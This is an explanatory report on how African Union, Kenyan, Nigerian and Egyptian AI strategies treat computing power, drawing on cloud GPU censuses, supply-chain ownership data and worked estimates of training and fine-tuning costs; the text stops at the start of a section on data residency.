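# Compute access demands in African and Latin American AI strategies

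## What is AI compute, and who supplies it?

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence systems: the chips, the machines that hold them and time on those machines. Governments in Africa and Latin America have made it a central subject of their AI policies. The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in 2024, Brazil drew up a national plan for 2024 to 2028, and other governments in both regions have written their own documents. These documents describe computing power as scarce, unfairly shared and largely under foreign control, and they call for more of it.

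That wish is in tension with a proposal from AI governance researchers to regulate AI through compute. They see compute as a good target because chips and data centres are easier to observe than data or algorithms. A compute-limiting regime is any international arrangement that caps, licenses, registers or withholds computing power for AI. It can apply to chip sales, the data centres that house the chips, or the amount of computation used for a single model.

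### Chips, training and inference

Most AI work runs on accelerators, chips built to perform thousands of arithmetic operations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Accelerators suit neural networks, which consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Engineers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. They measure a machine's speed in petaflops, where one petaflops is 10^15 operations per second. A speed in petaflops means little without the numerical precision, because the same chip runs many times faster on shorter numbers. Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, while AI can use 16 or 8 bits. If a government announces a supercomputer's petaflops without the precision, it may be describing a large AI machine or quite a small one.

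Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators, connected by fast links, for weeks or months. Inference breaks into small jobs that older chips can handle, but it continues for as long as anyone uses the product. Fine-tuning falls between the two and trains an existing model further on a smaller body of new data. Most governments that sponsor a model fine-tune an existing one, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

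Suppose a university group wants to adapt an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to Swahili, using a billion tokens, or word fragments, of text. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP

An Nvidia H100, the leading accelerator of 2023, might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second on such a job, so one pass through the text would take a single chip about 33 hours. Memory is the tighter constraint. Updating every parameter in the standard way takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes in total, and an H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes. The group must therefore either spread the job over several linked accelerators or freeze the model and train a small add-on to it. It also needs clean text, engineers, a budget for failed runs, and a machine that keeps running afterwards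 to serve the model to users. This is far below the scale of a frontier laboratory, but a department with no accelerators and no money to rent them still cannot do it.

Organisations that need AI compute usually rent it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how cloud providers rent out computing power from their own data centres, commonly by the GPU-hour, with separate charges for storage and network use. Qhala, a Kenyan company building a language model for African languages, rents from data centres outside Africa. A 2025 New York Times report by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, republished by the NZ Herald, found that Qhala's staff crammed their work into the morning, when most American programmers were asleep and data moved faster.

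### The supply chain

**Chip design.** Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of AI chips. AMD sells a competing chip, Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. As of June 2026, CNAS found Nvidia GPUs in 45% of the government-backed infrastructure projects on its index.

Nvidia does not own an advanced chip factory. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes most advanced AI chips as American designs made in Taiwan and South Korea. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates fabrication. As of 2024, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

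**Servers.** Other firms mount the chips in servers and wire the servers together. The CNAS index repeatedly lists HPE, Dell and Supermicro from the United States and Lenovo from China, with Cisco supplying network equipment.

A data centre supplies computing hardware with power, cooling and network connections. Different parties may own the building, own the hardware and use it. According to Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), about 60% of data centres belong to the company that uses the hardware, and about 40% are colocation sites, where a specialist firm houses other people's machines. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports more than 140 colocation and hyperscale (very large cloud) centres in Africa, and lists 64 in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria and 19 in Kenya. These counts are a poor measure of AI compute, since probably only a small fraction of data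 centres anywhere hold large accelerator clusters.

**Electricity.** Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* that 1,024 H100 GPUs need 1.31 megawatts, based on a draw of up to 10.2 kilowatts per eight-GPU server. Cooling and other overheads raise that to 1.57 megawatts in an efficient new building and 2.35 in a typical company facility in a hot climate. The main supplier is usually the national grid, and many African grids are weak. Kenya, South Africa and North Africa have relatively stable supply, though South Africa has a history of scheduled cuts, while blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa. Citing the International Energy Agency, Syed and colleagues report that Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together receive under 4% of new data-centre capacity.

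*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) estimates that Amazon holds 30 to 31% of the global cloud infrastructure market and Microsoft about 20%. Those shares cover every kind of cloud service, not only AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 Google alone owned about a quarter of the computing power of the world's AI chips, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's quarterly series.

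**Software.** Programmers use AI chips through a layer of software that the chip's vendor usually writes. Most AI software was developed on Nvidia's, called CUDA, and has to be adapted and retested to run on AMD or Intel chips. According to CIO Dive, a Stanford study of the "sovereign AI" packages that large vendors sell to governments found that adopting Nvidia's could lock a buyer in because switching would be costly.

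### The Oxford census

Nobody publishes a list of where the world's accelerators are. The best-known attempt to map them is *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), a census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, three researchers associated with the Oxford Internet Institute. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and listed every cloud region, which is a cluster of connected data centres where a customer can choose to run a job. They also recorded which Nvidia chips were for rent in each region. The chips that mattered to the results were the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023).

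They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. They then sorted countries by their best chip. Seventeen countries, including China and India, had an A100 or H100 and so could host the training of serious models. These became the "Compute North". Thirteen had nothing newer than the V100, which the researchers judged better suited to running models than to developing them, and these became the "Compute South". Every other country fell into the "Compute Desert", where none of the six providers offered GPUs for rent.

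South Africa was the only African country outside the Compute Desert, with V100s in one of its three regions. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru were all in the Compute South. The paper's text counts five GPU regions in Latin America, but its country table adds up to six, including two in Mexico. Not every country in the Compute Desert was poor, since it also included Norway, Finland and the United Arab Emirates. The paper points out that rich countries there can build their own machines or rely on allies, while poor countries have few of these options.

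In ten interviews, experts suggested possible reasons for the pattern. Developers lose little by sending training jobs to the United States, so providers gain from putting their best chips in a few very large sites. Inference works less well over long distances, which would explain why the older chips had spread further. If this account is right, the distribution of chips will not even out with time alone.

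The division between Compute North and Compute South is less sharp than it sounds. The OECD, which now runs an automated version of the census, classes the V100 as capable of fine-tuning as well as inference. If so, the Swahili project could have run, though slowly, in a GPU region in South Africa, even though the country was in the Compute South.

The larger weakness is that the method records which chips a region offers but not how many. A site with a few dozen GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Providers keep the quantities secret, but the interviewees generally agreed that US regions were likely to hold more of any given chip, in which case the true gap is wider than the map shows. The census also left out Google's own accelerators, private company clusters, smaller local cloud firms and government supercomputers, so it would miss a state-owned machine even where a country's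 strategy centres on one.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the exercise in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), using data from the end of 2024 and adding three European providers. They estimated that the nine companies they studied made up about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the fullest press account of the results.

| | Lehdonvirta and colleagues, October 2023 | Hawkins and colleagues, end of 2024 |
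|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with accelerators | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with accelerators | 30 | 33 |
| Of these, with training hardware | 17 | 24 |
| Regions with accelerators in the US | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with accelerators in China | 27 | 22 |
| African hosts | South Africa | South Africa |
| South American hosts | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru | Brazil |

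Part of the growth comes from the three extra providers. The South American row calls for the same caution because Argentina, Chile and Peru had only one GPU region each in 2023, and a country with a single region can disappear from the count when one company changes its catalogue. Six large providers opened 15 new regions in 2025, including Amazon's in Mexico, according to S&P Global (2026). But a new region may not have accelerators; 93 of the 225 regions at the end of 2024 had none. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts Africa and Latin America together at 3% of the world's computing power.

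### Location, ownership and origin

The follow-up study was mainly about what it means for a country to "have" compute. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three things that national strategies often treat as one: where the machine is located, which country's company owns it, and which country's company designed its chips.

The 132 regions with accelerators were in 33 countries, but American companies ran 87 of them, including 63 outside the United States. Chinese companies ran 39 and European companies 6, according to the NZ Herald report. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart built on the Oxford data, shows that American chipmakers made over 95% of the accelerators and that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers. Even among Chinese-run hubs abroad, all but three used Nvidia chips.

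Counting regions overstates China's share of AI computing power. Chinese companies ran 30% of the regions in the census but owned about 5% of the world's AI computing power a year later, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures cover different sets of machines, but the gap is wide enough to be a good reason not to use shares of regions to measure shares of computing power.

Each kind of control gives a government something different. Location gives it jurisdiction over infrastructure on its territory, so it can inspect the site, require registration or forbid certain uses. As Lehdonvirta told TIME, "then you can enforce compliance." Ownership determines who gets time on the machine, at what price, and which home government the operator must obey. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can issue warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Chip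 origin matters most when a country next buys chips, because the supplier's government can impose export controls, which restrict which foreign buyers may receive a technology.

An American company's data centre in São Paulo would give Brazil domestic location, but not domestic ownership or domestic chips. A government-owned cluster of Nvidia chips in Nairobi would give Kenya both location and ownership. The computing time that Qhala rents overseas gives Kenya none of the three, though it does let the company work. Compute sovereignty means a country's ability to decide how it uses the computing power it relies on, and to keep using it if a foreign supplier or government objects. The strictest test in the follow-up study required computing power to be on domestic territory and run by a domestically owned provider, and only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met it.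 The study acknowledges that local firms too small for its census may add meaningful capacity.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader dataset. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total investment value, which the researchers use as a rough stand-in for computing capacity. American operators were present throughout the Americas, while Chinese ones clustered in a narrower group of countries that included Ghana, Senegal and Zambia. The researchers could not identify an operator for more than half the projects, so the 48% is a first estimate and could change substantially.

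### What a strategy commits a government to

A national AI strategy is a statement of intent in which a ministry or cabinet sets out aims and often lists actions. It seldom commits a budget. Before a country gets a new computer, a legislature or finance ministry has to release the money, an agency has to sign a contract, and a supplier has to deliver the machine. Somebody then has to pay for electricity and staff every year. A change of government can stop the process at any of these points, even if nobody repeals the strategy.

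CNAS warns that its investment totals mix announced roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because it isn't always clear from the underlying documents which is which. In those totals, ten countries account for roughly 90% of disclosed spending, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two-thirds. Most other countries have one-off projects, and CNAS (2026) noted in August that some were not yet operating.

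## What does the African Union's strategy say about compute?

The African Union can adopt a strategy but relies on its members, all 55 African countries, to carry it out. Its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has no budget and gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national plans.

The strategy took about five years to develop. In 2019, at a meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, the African Union's committee on communications technology asked member states to form a working group on AI and study a common African position. The committee approved a conceptual framework in November 2023. The Executive Council, a body of government ministers, endorsed the framework and told the African Union Commission, the bloc's secretariat, to write a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024, with technical support from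 UNESCO, and the Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra, Ghana, at its session of 18 and 19 July.

The strategy has five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, reducing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating across borders and raising investment. A later chapter lists six because it counts governance separately. The focus areas contain fifteen action areas, and computing power shares the sixth action area with datasets.

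The strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In 2025 and 2026, governments and African Union bodies were to write national strategies and rules, raise money, train staff and hold forums. A review follows in 2027, and work on "core projects" begins only in 2028. If the strategy led to a shared computing centre, its builders would have two or three years to finish it before the plan ends.

### The shortage

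In its chapter on what holds AI back in Africa, the African Union lists low internet use, scarce data, scarce skills and a lack of computing platforms. It calls the absence of computers powerful enough to train large models "one of the main barriers", and cites as evidence that all of the world's supercomputers were in 30 countries in 2023. That figure doesn't show how many of those countries are African or whether the machines suit AI. The African Union also calls limited awareness of AI among workers "the biggest barrier" to adoption. The two claims are compatible, since a firm can use an AI product without training a model, but even in its diagnosis the African Union did not rank compute first.

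According to the strategy's passage on computing platforms, most African countries lack advanced GPUs in their universities and research institutes. International research networks could connect African scientists to machines abroad, but the African Union writes that "the lack of adequate bandwidth and data sovereignty regulations" makes this difficult. It's unclear whether the problem is rules that keep data in the country or a lack of rules for sending it abroad safely. If existing rules are the problem, governments could give their researchers more computing power by changing those rules, without buying chips.

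The strategy supports its claim of a shortage with two figures. The first is that Africa had 15% of the world's population in 2023 but only 1.8% of the 5,364 larger data centres listed by the website Data Center Map. That is roughly 97 sites, about an eighth of what Africa would have if data centres were distributed by population, or a tenth using the 18% population share the strategy gives elsewhere. The second is that Africa meets only about 10% of its demand for data centres, but the strategy gives no source for this and doesn't explain how demand was measured.

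Both figures come from a passage about storage and, like other counts of data centres, are weak evidence about AI compute. The Oxford census is better evidence, and it lists South Africa as the only African country that hosts GPUs.

In the strategy, the African Union also calls for renewable energy for data centres, computing platforms and broadband networks, because power cuts have led many sites to use generators and battery systems as their main supply. A government that bought accelerators without solving this problem could not run them reliably.

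### The remedies

The proposed remedies are mostly about data. The passage on computing platforms ends with four recommendations, three of which concern data policies, data protection and shared pools of data. The fourth is to analyse what computing platforms and energy-efficient data centres Africa needs. Of the five actions that follow, four are about data and the fifth is for research on infrastructure needs and forums to encourage investment. The African Union writes that investing in compute is important, but none of the five actions commits anyone to invest or names a facility, capacity, budget or buyer.

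Other parts of the strategy follow the same pattern:

| Part of the strategy | Need described | Main actions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing platforms | GPUs for universities; more and greener data centres | Study requirements; hold investment forums |
| Research | Centres of excellence with GPUs, cloud access and supercomputers | Map research gaps; help existing centres work together |
| Investment | More money from African governments and firms | Assess readiness; write a toolkit; raise awareness |
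| Cooperation within Africa | Easier access to computing platforms for researchers | Workshops; an online exchange; joint research programmes with funding |
| Partnerships outside Africa | Money and technical help | Seek assistance; create a regional AI fund; hold two financing forums by 2030 |

The joint research programmes and the regional fund could in principle pay for machines, though neither entry mentions compute. In the strategy's opening call for action, the African Union asks private companies and foreign development partners to help build computing capabilities. Its requests to member states cover national strategies, talent, funding, start-ups and regulation, but not compute.

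This caution is defensible. The Commission can't buy a supercomputer on behalf of 55 governments with very different power grids, but it already has a continental framework for data policy to build on. Studying demand first could also prevent waste. AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, recorded in a February 2024 draft that AI experts thought it impractical to set up data centres without reliable energy and enough customers to keep them busy. Under the strategy, the Commission is also to write a separate five-year implementation plan, where sites and budgets would naturally belong.

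But the same draft also asked for actual computing centres, five months before ministers adopted a strategy that did not.

### The development agency's roadmap

The African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), an expert group that advises AUDA-NEPAD, wrote the draft as a contribution to the continental strategy. AUDA-NEPAD wanted African countries to set up high-performance computing centres by 2030, powered by green energy, with generators and cloud services to cover power cuts. It suggested removing taxes on digital equipment and finding out what banks, telecoms companies and online retailers would need before they used local data centres. It also proposed bargaining with Meta, the owner of Facebook, for access to the small coastal computing centres that come with its fibre connections.

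The final version of the roadmap appeared in February 2025 and covers 2025 to 2030. AUDA-NEPAD presents it as a way to turn the continental strategy into practical steps, and it goes much further than the strategy on compute. It calls for supercomputing hubs shared by universities and start-ups, lower import duties on AI hardware, affordable GPUs, and dedicated data centres "to reduce reliance on foreign-owned AI infrastructure". It also calls for multinational technology companies to invest in African data centres and computing resources. This conflicts with the aim of reducing reliance on foreign-owned infrastructure, since a Microsoft data centre in Africa would still be foreign-owned, and the roadmap doesn't explain how to choose between the two aims.

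The money proposed is small. An annex sets out a $200 million investment fund and a $100 million grant fund, each lasting five years. The investment fund would buy shares in AI companies and lend to them. The grant fund would give 70% of its money to start-ups and 30% to research. The main text of the roadmap also expects the investment fund to support infrastructure, but the annex sets nothing aside for it. The research share comes to $30 million over five years, or about $109,000 a year for each member state, and that would have to cover salaries as well as computing. For comparison, the same annex cites a South Korean investment of $642.5 million in advanced AI chips, more than twice the two African funds combined. (The separate Africa Declaration on AI proposed a fund of its own.)

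AUDA-NEPAD schedules regulation, university training, pilot projects and the launch of the funds for 2025 to 2027. It plans wider access to supercomputers for 2028 to 2030, about when the continental strategy's core projects are due. Its roadmap makes computing facilities an explicit goal but does not specify how many machines Africa needs, how large they should be or where they should be located.

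### Dependence on foreign technology

The African Union wants investment in AI to come mainly from African governments and companies, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". But it admits that finance from the African private sector is "insignificant", so the strategy also seeks money from development banks, donors, philanthropists and foreign companies. It notes that foreign companies often use data from African users, which suggests that they owe something in return, but it does not propose a tax or a duty to contribute.

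The African Union's strategy also raises concerns about dependence in data and culture. It says that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africa's population. It also warns that AI developed outside the continent may undermine national sovereignty, pan-African values and civil liberties, and that English-language models may spread the worldviews of rich countries at the expense of African languages.

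The African Union's strategy barely discusses the supply of hardware. It mentions GPUs twice, both times as equipment that researchers need, and semiconductor design once, in a list of niches that African companies might fill in the AI industry. It names no chipmaker or cloud provider. It also doesn't mention export controls, so it never considers what happens if an African government has the money for accelerators but a foreign government blocks the sale. African funding would help with ownership of the hardware but would not change where the chips come from.

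One possible reason for the silence is diplomatic. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), published by the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, examined 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found only scattered references to China, the United States and the European Union. Turobov thinks this helps the African Union keep its options open with all three. That could explain why the strategy names no suppliers. It explains less well why the strategy omits export controls, which the drafters could have discussed without naming a country. They may have seen money, electricity and skills as more pressing obstacles.

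### Safety and global negotiations

The African Union's discussion of AI safety begins with computer security. It defines a safe AI system as one that keeps out unauthorised users and suffers no data breaches, and whose operators quickly find and contain any breach that does occur. The strategy then covers wider harms from generative AI, including fraud, child abuse images, disinformation that weakens trust in elections, and failures in critical infrastructure. It also warns that a military AI system that wrongly predicted a conflict could help cause one, because each side would respond to the other's preparations with more of its own.

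The strategy's main remedies are an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety, and an annual safety conference. It gives little attention to loss of human control over AI, though it cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain that control. It also calls for the African Union Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It doesn't define these risks, assess their likelihood, or discuss limiting computing power to reduce them.

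One proposal comes close to a licensing system. A regional AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. The African Union sets no threshold, in FLOP or any other unit, and doesn't say whether the board could stop a project. Still, like licensing, the proposal is based on the idea that an outside body should examine some large AI projects before they go ahead. It doesn't imply consent to a global cap, since this would be an African board judging effects on Africa.

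The African Union considers its presence in international negotiations limited. Rich countries host most of the meetings, and travel to them is expensive. African governments often don't hear about relevant events in time, and the officials who attend lack the expertise for some technical discussions. Emigration adds to the problem, because African experts who have left the continent are often at the centre of these meetings. The African Union proposes to train diplomats, coordinate governments through the Commission, agree common African positions before major events, use its seat in the G20 and bid to host more meetings in Africa. If governments ever negotiate a limit on compute, they will probably do so in forums like these, and without such preparation African delegations might have little influence on the draft.

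The African Union is open to some binding limits on AI. Turobov reports that it has called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and that its documents describe warring parties in Libya routinely using them. It would be harder to persuade the African Union to accept a limit on compute, because it wants its members to have more.

### Ambition and delivery

Turobov's main finding is that the African Union treats its lack of capacity as a reason to act. It openly reports that about 590 million Africans have no electricity and that nearly 300 million live more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable broadband connection, and it uses those facts to argue for ambitious technology plans. He sees a risk that these plans will exceed what institutions can fund and enforce. Apart from the 2024 strategy and a few directives, most of the 99 documents are broad digital policies or communiqués.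 He also describes non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination.

The published account quotes the documents at length but gives little detail on how Turobov selected or coded them, so it is hard to tell how typical the quotations are. A study of policy texts also can't show whether ambitious language attracts money. Turobov's description only partly fits the strategy's compute passages. The vision is ambitious, with Africa as a key player in global AI, but the actions on compute are so modest that governments could complete them all by 2030 without installing an accelerator.

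In 2024, the African Union counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By December 2026, Kenya and Nigeria had also published national plans, while South Africa was still at the framework stage, according to Williams (2026) in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*. In late November, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* that Gabon was finalising its strategy after officials and development partners had reviewed a draft.

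It is uncertain how much of this is due to the African Union. Williams presents the national plans as putting continental guidance into action, but Rwanda published its AI policy in 2023, before the continental strategy existed. Other governments might well have written plans anyway, since many countries around the world were doing so.

There is less evidence on whether the African Union has met its own commitments. The timetable scheduled an AI advisory board and a set of designated centres of excellence for 2025 and 2026. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database that an analyst updated in May 2026, describes an African AI readiness index and the 2027 review as planned. The entry summarises the strategy and does not track delivery, so it doesn't show whether the advisory board, the regional fund or the annual safety conference exists.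 The review comes before the core projects begin, so governments could use it to add computing facilities to them.

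## What compute do African national strategies ask for?

National governments have gone further on compute than the African Union, which planned only to study its members' needs. Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt have each decided that they need computing hardware on their own territory and have listed projects to get it.

Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence issued its second strategy on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*. The Government of Egypt's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* builds on a 2021 first edition and runs to 2030. The Government of Kenya launched its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) on 27 March, according to Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy*. Nigeria's communications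 ministry (FMCIDE) released a draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) and published the final version in September 2025. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026) reports that the final version keeps the computing centres and clean-energy clusters proposed in the draft.

In *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts Kenya as the 16th African country with a national AI strategy. The African Union counted only six stand-alone strategies in 2024, so the two counts probably used different definitions. Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt are among the continent's larger economies, and smaller countries may well ask for less compute.

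| | Kenya | Nigeria (2024 draft) | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025–2030 | 2024–2028; final version 2025–2029 | 2025–2030 |
| Machines at home | Three AI-capable data centres | National high-performance computing centres; clean-energy AI clusters | Domestic data centres; cloud and computing services |
| Chips | A national plant for AI chips | Preference for Nigerian-made AI hardware | – |
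| Rented capacity | Free cloud credits among the resources for 500 start-ups | Less dependence on "virtual AI environments" | – |
| Main use | Training local models; start-ups and research | Researchers, start-ups and businesses | A national language model; industry applications |
| Dates | Data centres and chip plant within five years | More private investment within three years | Five-year plan |
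| Sources of money | Public AI fund, partnerships with companies, pension funds | Tax breaks and private investment | Multi-year funding targets |
| Data rules | Stricter data residency | Compliance with the 2023 Data Protection Act | National data governance and a data exchange platform |

### What is scarce

The Government of Kenya writes that a lack of computing power, broadband and energy efficiency holds back large-scale AI, including large language models. It also cites unreliable networks and interruptions to the supply of electricity and of water, which many data centres use for cooling. Elsewhere it calls Kenya's digital infrastructure "robust" and counts geothermal energy as an advantage. These descriptions are compatible. The government says existing data centres can support AI on a small scale, and a country can have plenty of geothermal energy but an unreliable grid.

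Kenya is short of internet access and advanced AI skills as well as computing power. About 41% of Kenyans used the internet in early 2024, and a national broadband programme comes first on the government's list of infrastructure projects. Kenya also reports a "huge shortage" of people with the advanced skills to design and train models.

FMCIDE listed a lack of affordable high-performance computing (supercomputers and large clusters) among Nigeria's weaknesses, along with unreliable energy and telecoms. Using a commercial directory, it counted six data centres run by five operators. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* later listed 28, so the count depends heavily on the source. Nigeria's average download speed was about 35 megabits per second in April 2024, against a world average of 93, which slows data transfers for researchers who rent GPUs abroad.

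The Government of Egypt makes an economic case for compute, citing a finding that each extra point on an international computing index is associated with 1.8% more GDP and 3.5% more digital economic activity. The finding comes from a white paper by the research firm IDC, announced by Inspur Information, a Chinese company that sells servers. At least part of the correlation probably arises because richer countries can afford more computers, so it is a poor guide to what Egypt would gain from buying them.

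### Machines at home

Kenya wants three AI-capable data centres that meet TIA-942, an American standard that covers matters such as power, cooling, cabling and security. A building can meet the standard without containing any accelerators. Kenya's indicators are the number of centres that meet the standard, with "GPUs" added in brackets, and the share of public-sector computing capacity that joins a national cluster. Neither indicator sets a minimum number of chips, so Kenya could reach its target with three quite small machines.

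Kenya's strategy also calls for a national factory that would produce AI chips within five years and export semiconductors to the rest of Africa. This is far harder, since even Nvidia relies on other companies' factories for its advanced chips. Kenya might be able to make simpler chips or assemble devices, which the strategy lists as a separate project, but it is very unlikely to produce a competitive AI accelerator by 2030.

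The cloud credits get much less space but could help sooner. The Swahili fine-tuning job from the first section needs about 33 hours of H100 time for one pass through the text, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Fifty passes, to allow for experiments and failures, would cost $5,000, and giving that amount to all 500 start-ups would cost $2.5 million. Kenya doesn't name a provider or a value for the credits. The machines would remain abroad, but the credits suit the government's stated preference for small models and models that run on local devices.

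FMCIDE's plan for Nigeria was closer to a public research service. It proposed national computing centres and promised to arrange access for researchers, start-ups and businesses. It also proposed AI clusters that would draw less than half their power from the national grid, to protect supply to households.

That condition would affect what Nigeria could build. The cluster of 1,024 H100s that Syed and colleagues analysed needs up to 2.35 megawatts. More than half of that, about 1.2 megawatts, would have to come from elsewhere. If solar panels deliver a fifth of their rated output on average, the operator would need about 6 megawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. This is feasible for one cluster of that size, but the operator would have to pay for a small power station as well as the computer.

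Egypt's vision is a "national foundational model" that would support Egyptian industry and make the country a leader in Africa and the Arab region. Its detailed plans are to choose suitable language models, collect data for priority sectors, and fine-tune the models for Arabic. These plans are more modest than training a large model from scratch, which the phrase "national foundational model" suggests.

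The choice between the two makes an enormous difference to the machine Egypt needs. The Swahili job takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, takes:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 15,000 times as much. One H100 running at the speed assumed earlier would need 57 years, and a thousand of them would need about three weeks. One deliverable of Egypt's model programme is "Compute infrastructure installed", which could mean a few servers or a large cluster.

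All three governments also want to lead the region. Kenya hopes to become Africa's leading hub for AI models, and FMCIDE saw a chance for Nigeria to be "the leader of AI in Africa". This could make it harder to agree on a shared African facility, because each government would want to host it.

### Foreign suppliers

Unlike the African Union, the Government of Kenya discusses export controls, as one reason the country may struggle to compete. It writes that a few suppliers in developed economies dominate the market for GPUs and specialised AI chips, and that export controls, high costs or shortages could limit Kenya's access. Kenya also relies on foreign data centres to store and process data about its own people, and the government fears that this could lead to exploitation of the data, outside manipulation and threats to national security.

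Kenya's projects deal with the second danger better than the first. New data centres would bring data home, but the operators would fill them with imported chips. The government also plans partnerships with global technology companies to develop its infrastructure. As evidence of its own support for AI, it cites a $1 billion initiative by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. (That initiative includes the planned data centre at Olkaria.)

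Kenya's AI strategy does not seem to have fully worked out how much influence foreign suppliers have. It rates various groups by their interest in the strategy and their power to reward or punish it. Infrastructure providers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, get a "low" for influence, and the strategy plans to involve them only periodically. Yet a few pages later it describes a handful of foreign suppliers as able to hold back Kenya's whole AI industry.

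Nigeria's draft has a similar tension. FMCIDE wanted to favour domestic hardware and reduce dependence on "virtual AI environments", which presumably means rented cloud services. But it also said that four recommendations from a Google report would guide its strategy, and one of them was "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", under which public bodies use cloud services by default. Google sells those services, and the policy would make Nigeria more dependent on rented capacity unless it had strong providers of its own.

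Foreign suppliers also took part in the drafting. The final *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the government's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), lists about 150 contributors, including seven people from Huawei, five each from Microsoft and Meta, three from Amazon and two from Google. The list doesn't show who influenced which passage, and most contributors came from elsewhere, including many Nigerian universities. A government that needs chips and cloud services has good reason to consult the companies that sell them, but these companies had an interest in whether Nigeria chose to own or rent its compute.

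FMCIDE listed "disrupted supply chains" among the general threats to Nigerian AI, but did not include a foreign refusal to sell chips in its register of six risks to the strategy itself. Those six were funding, skills, ethics, data security, slow private adoption and rapid technological change.

### Money and approval

The table of infrastructure projects in Kenya's strategy lists outcomes and indicators but not costs. The government hopes to create a national AI fund from research money, which it puts at 2% of GDP, and to attract pension funds and private investors. It aims for two infrastructure partnerships with companies in five years. The strategy also reports a lack of government-funded AI research, so the fund would start from a low level of public funding.

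FMCIDE's draft had headings for milestones and funding but no text beneath them. The final version has some measurable targets. The OECD mentions two: giving at least 70% of Nigeria's young workforce AI-related skills and cutting unemployment by five percentage points. It also notes that Nigeria's public spending on research and development is about 0.2% of GDP, against a global average of 2.2%. In March 2026, six months after the strategy was published, Techeconomy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) described it as ready for rollout but still awaiting final approval from the National Assembly.

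Some of the work went ahead without final approval. NCAIR's *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026) lists ₦12 billion for research clusters in the digital economy, support for 45 researchers and start-ups, more than 6,000 hours of speech data and six homegrown language models. The ₦12 billion was worth less than $10 million at 2025 exchange rates, and it covers digital research generally. The six models suggest that Nigerian developers were already getting computing time from somewhere, though the number of models is weak evidence of their size or quality.

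Egypt calls for "ambitious, multi-year funding targets" and names core AI infrastructure as an investment priority, but its passage on funding doesn't set an amount. Its headline goals don't specify an amount of computing power either, though they include 30,000 AI specialists by 2030, more than 250 successful AI companies and 6,000 research publications a year.

### Data that has to stay in the country

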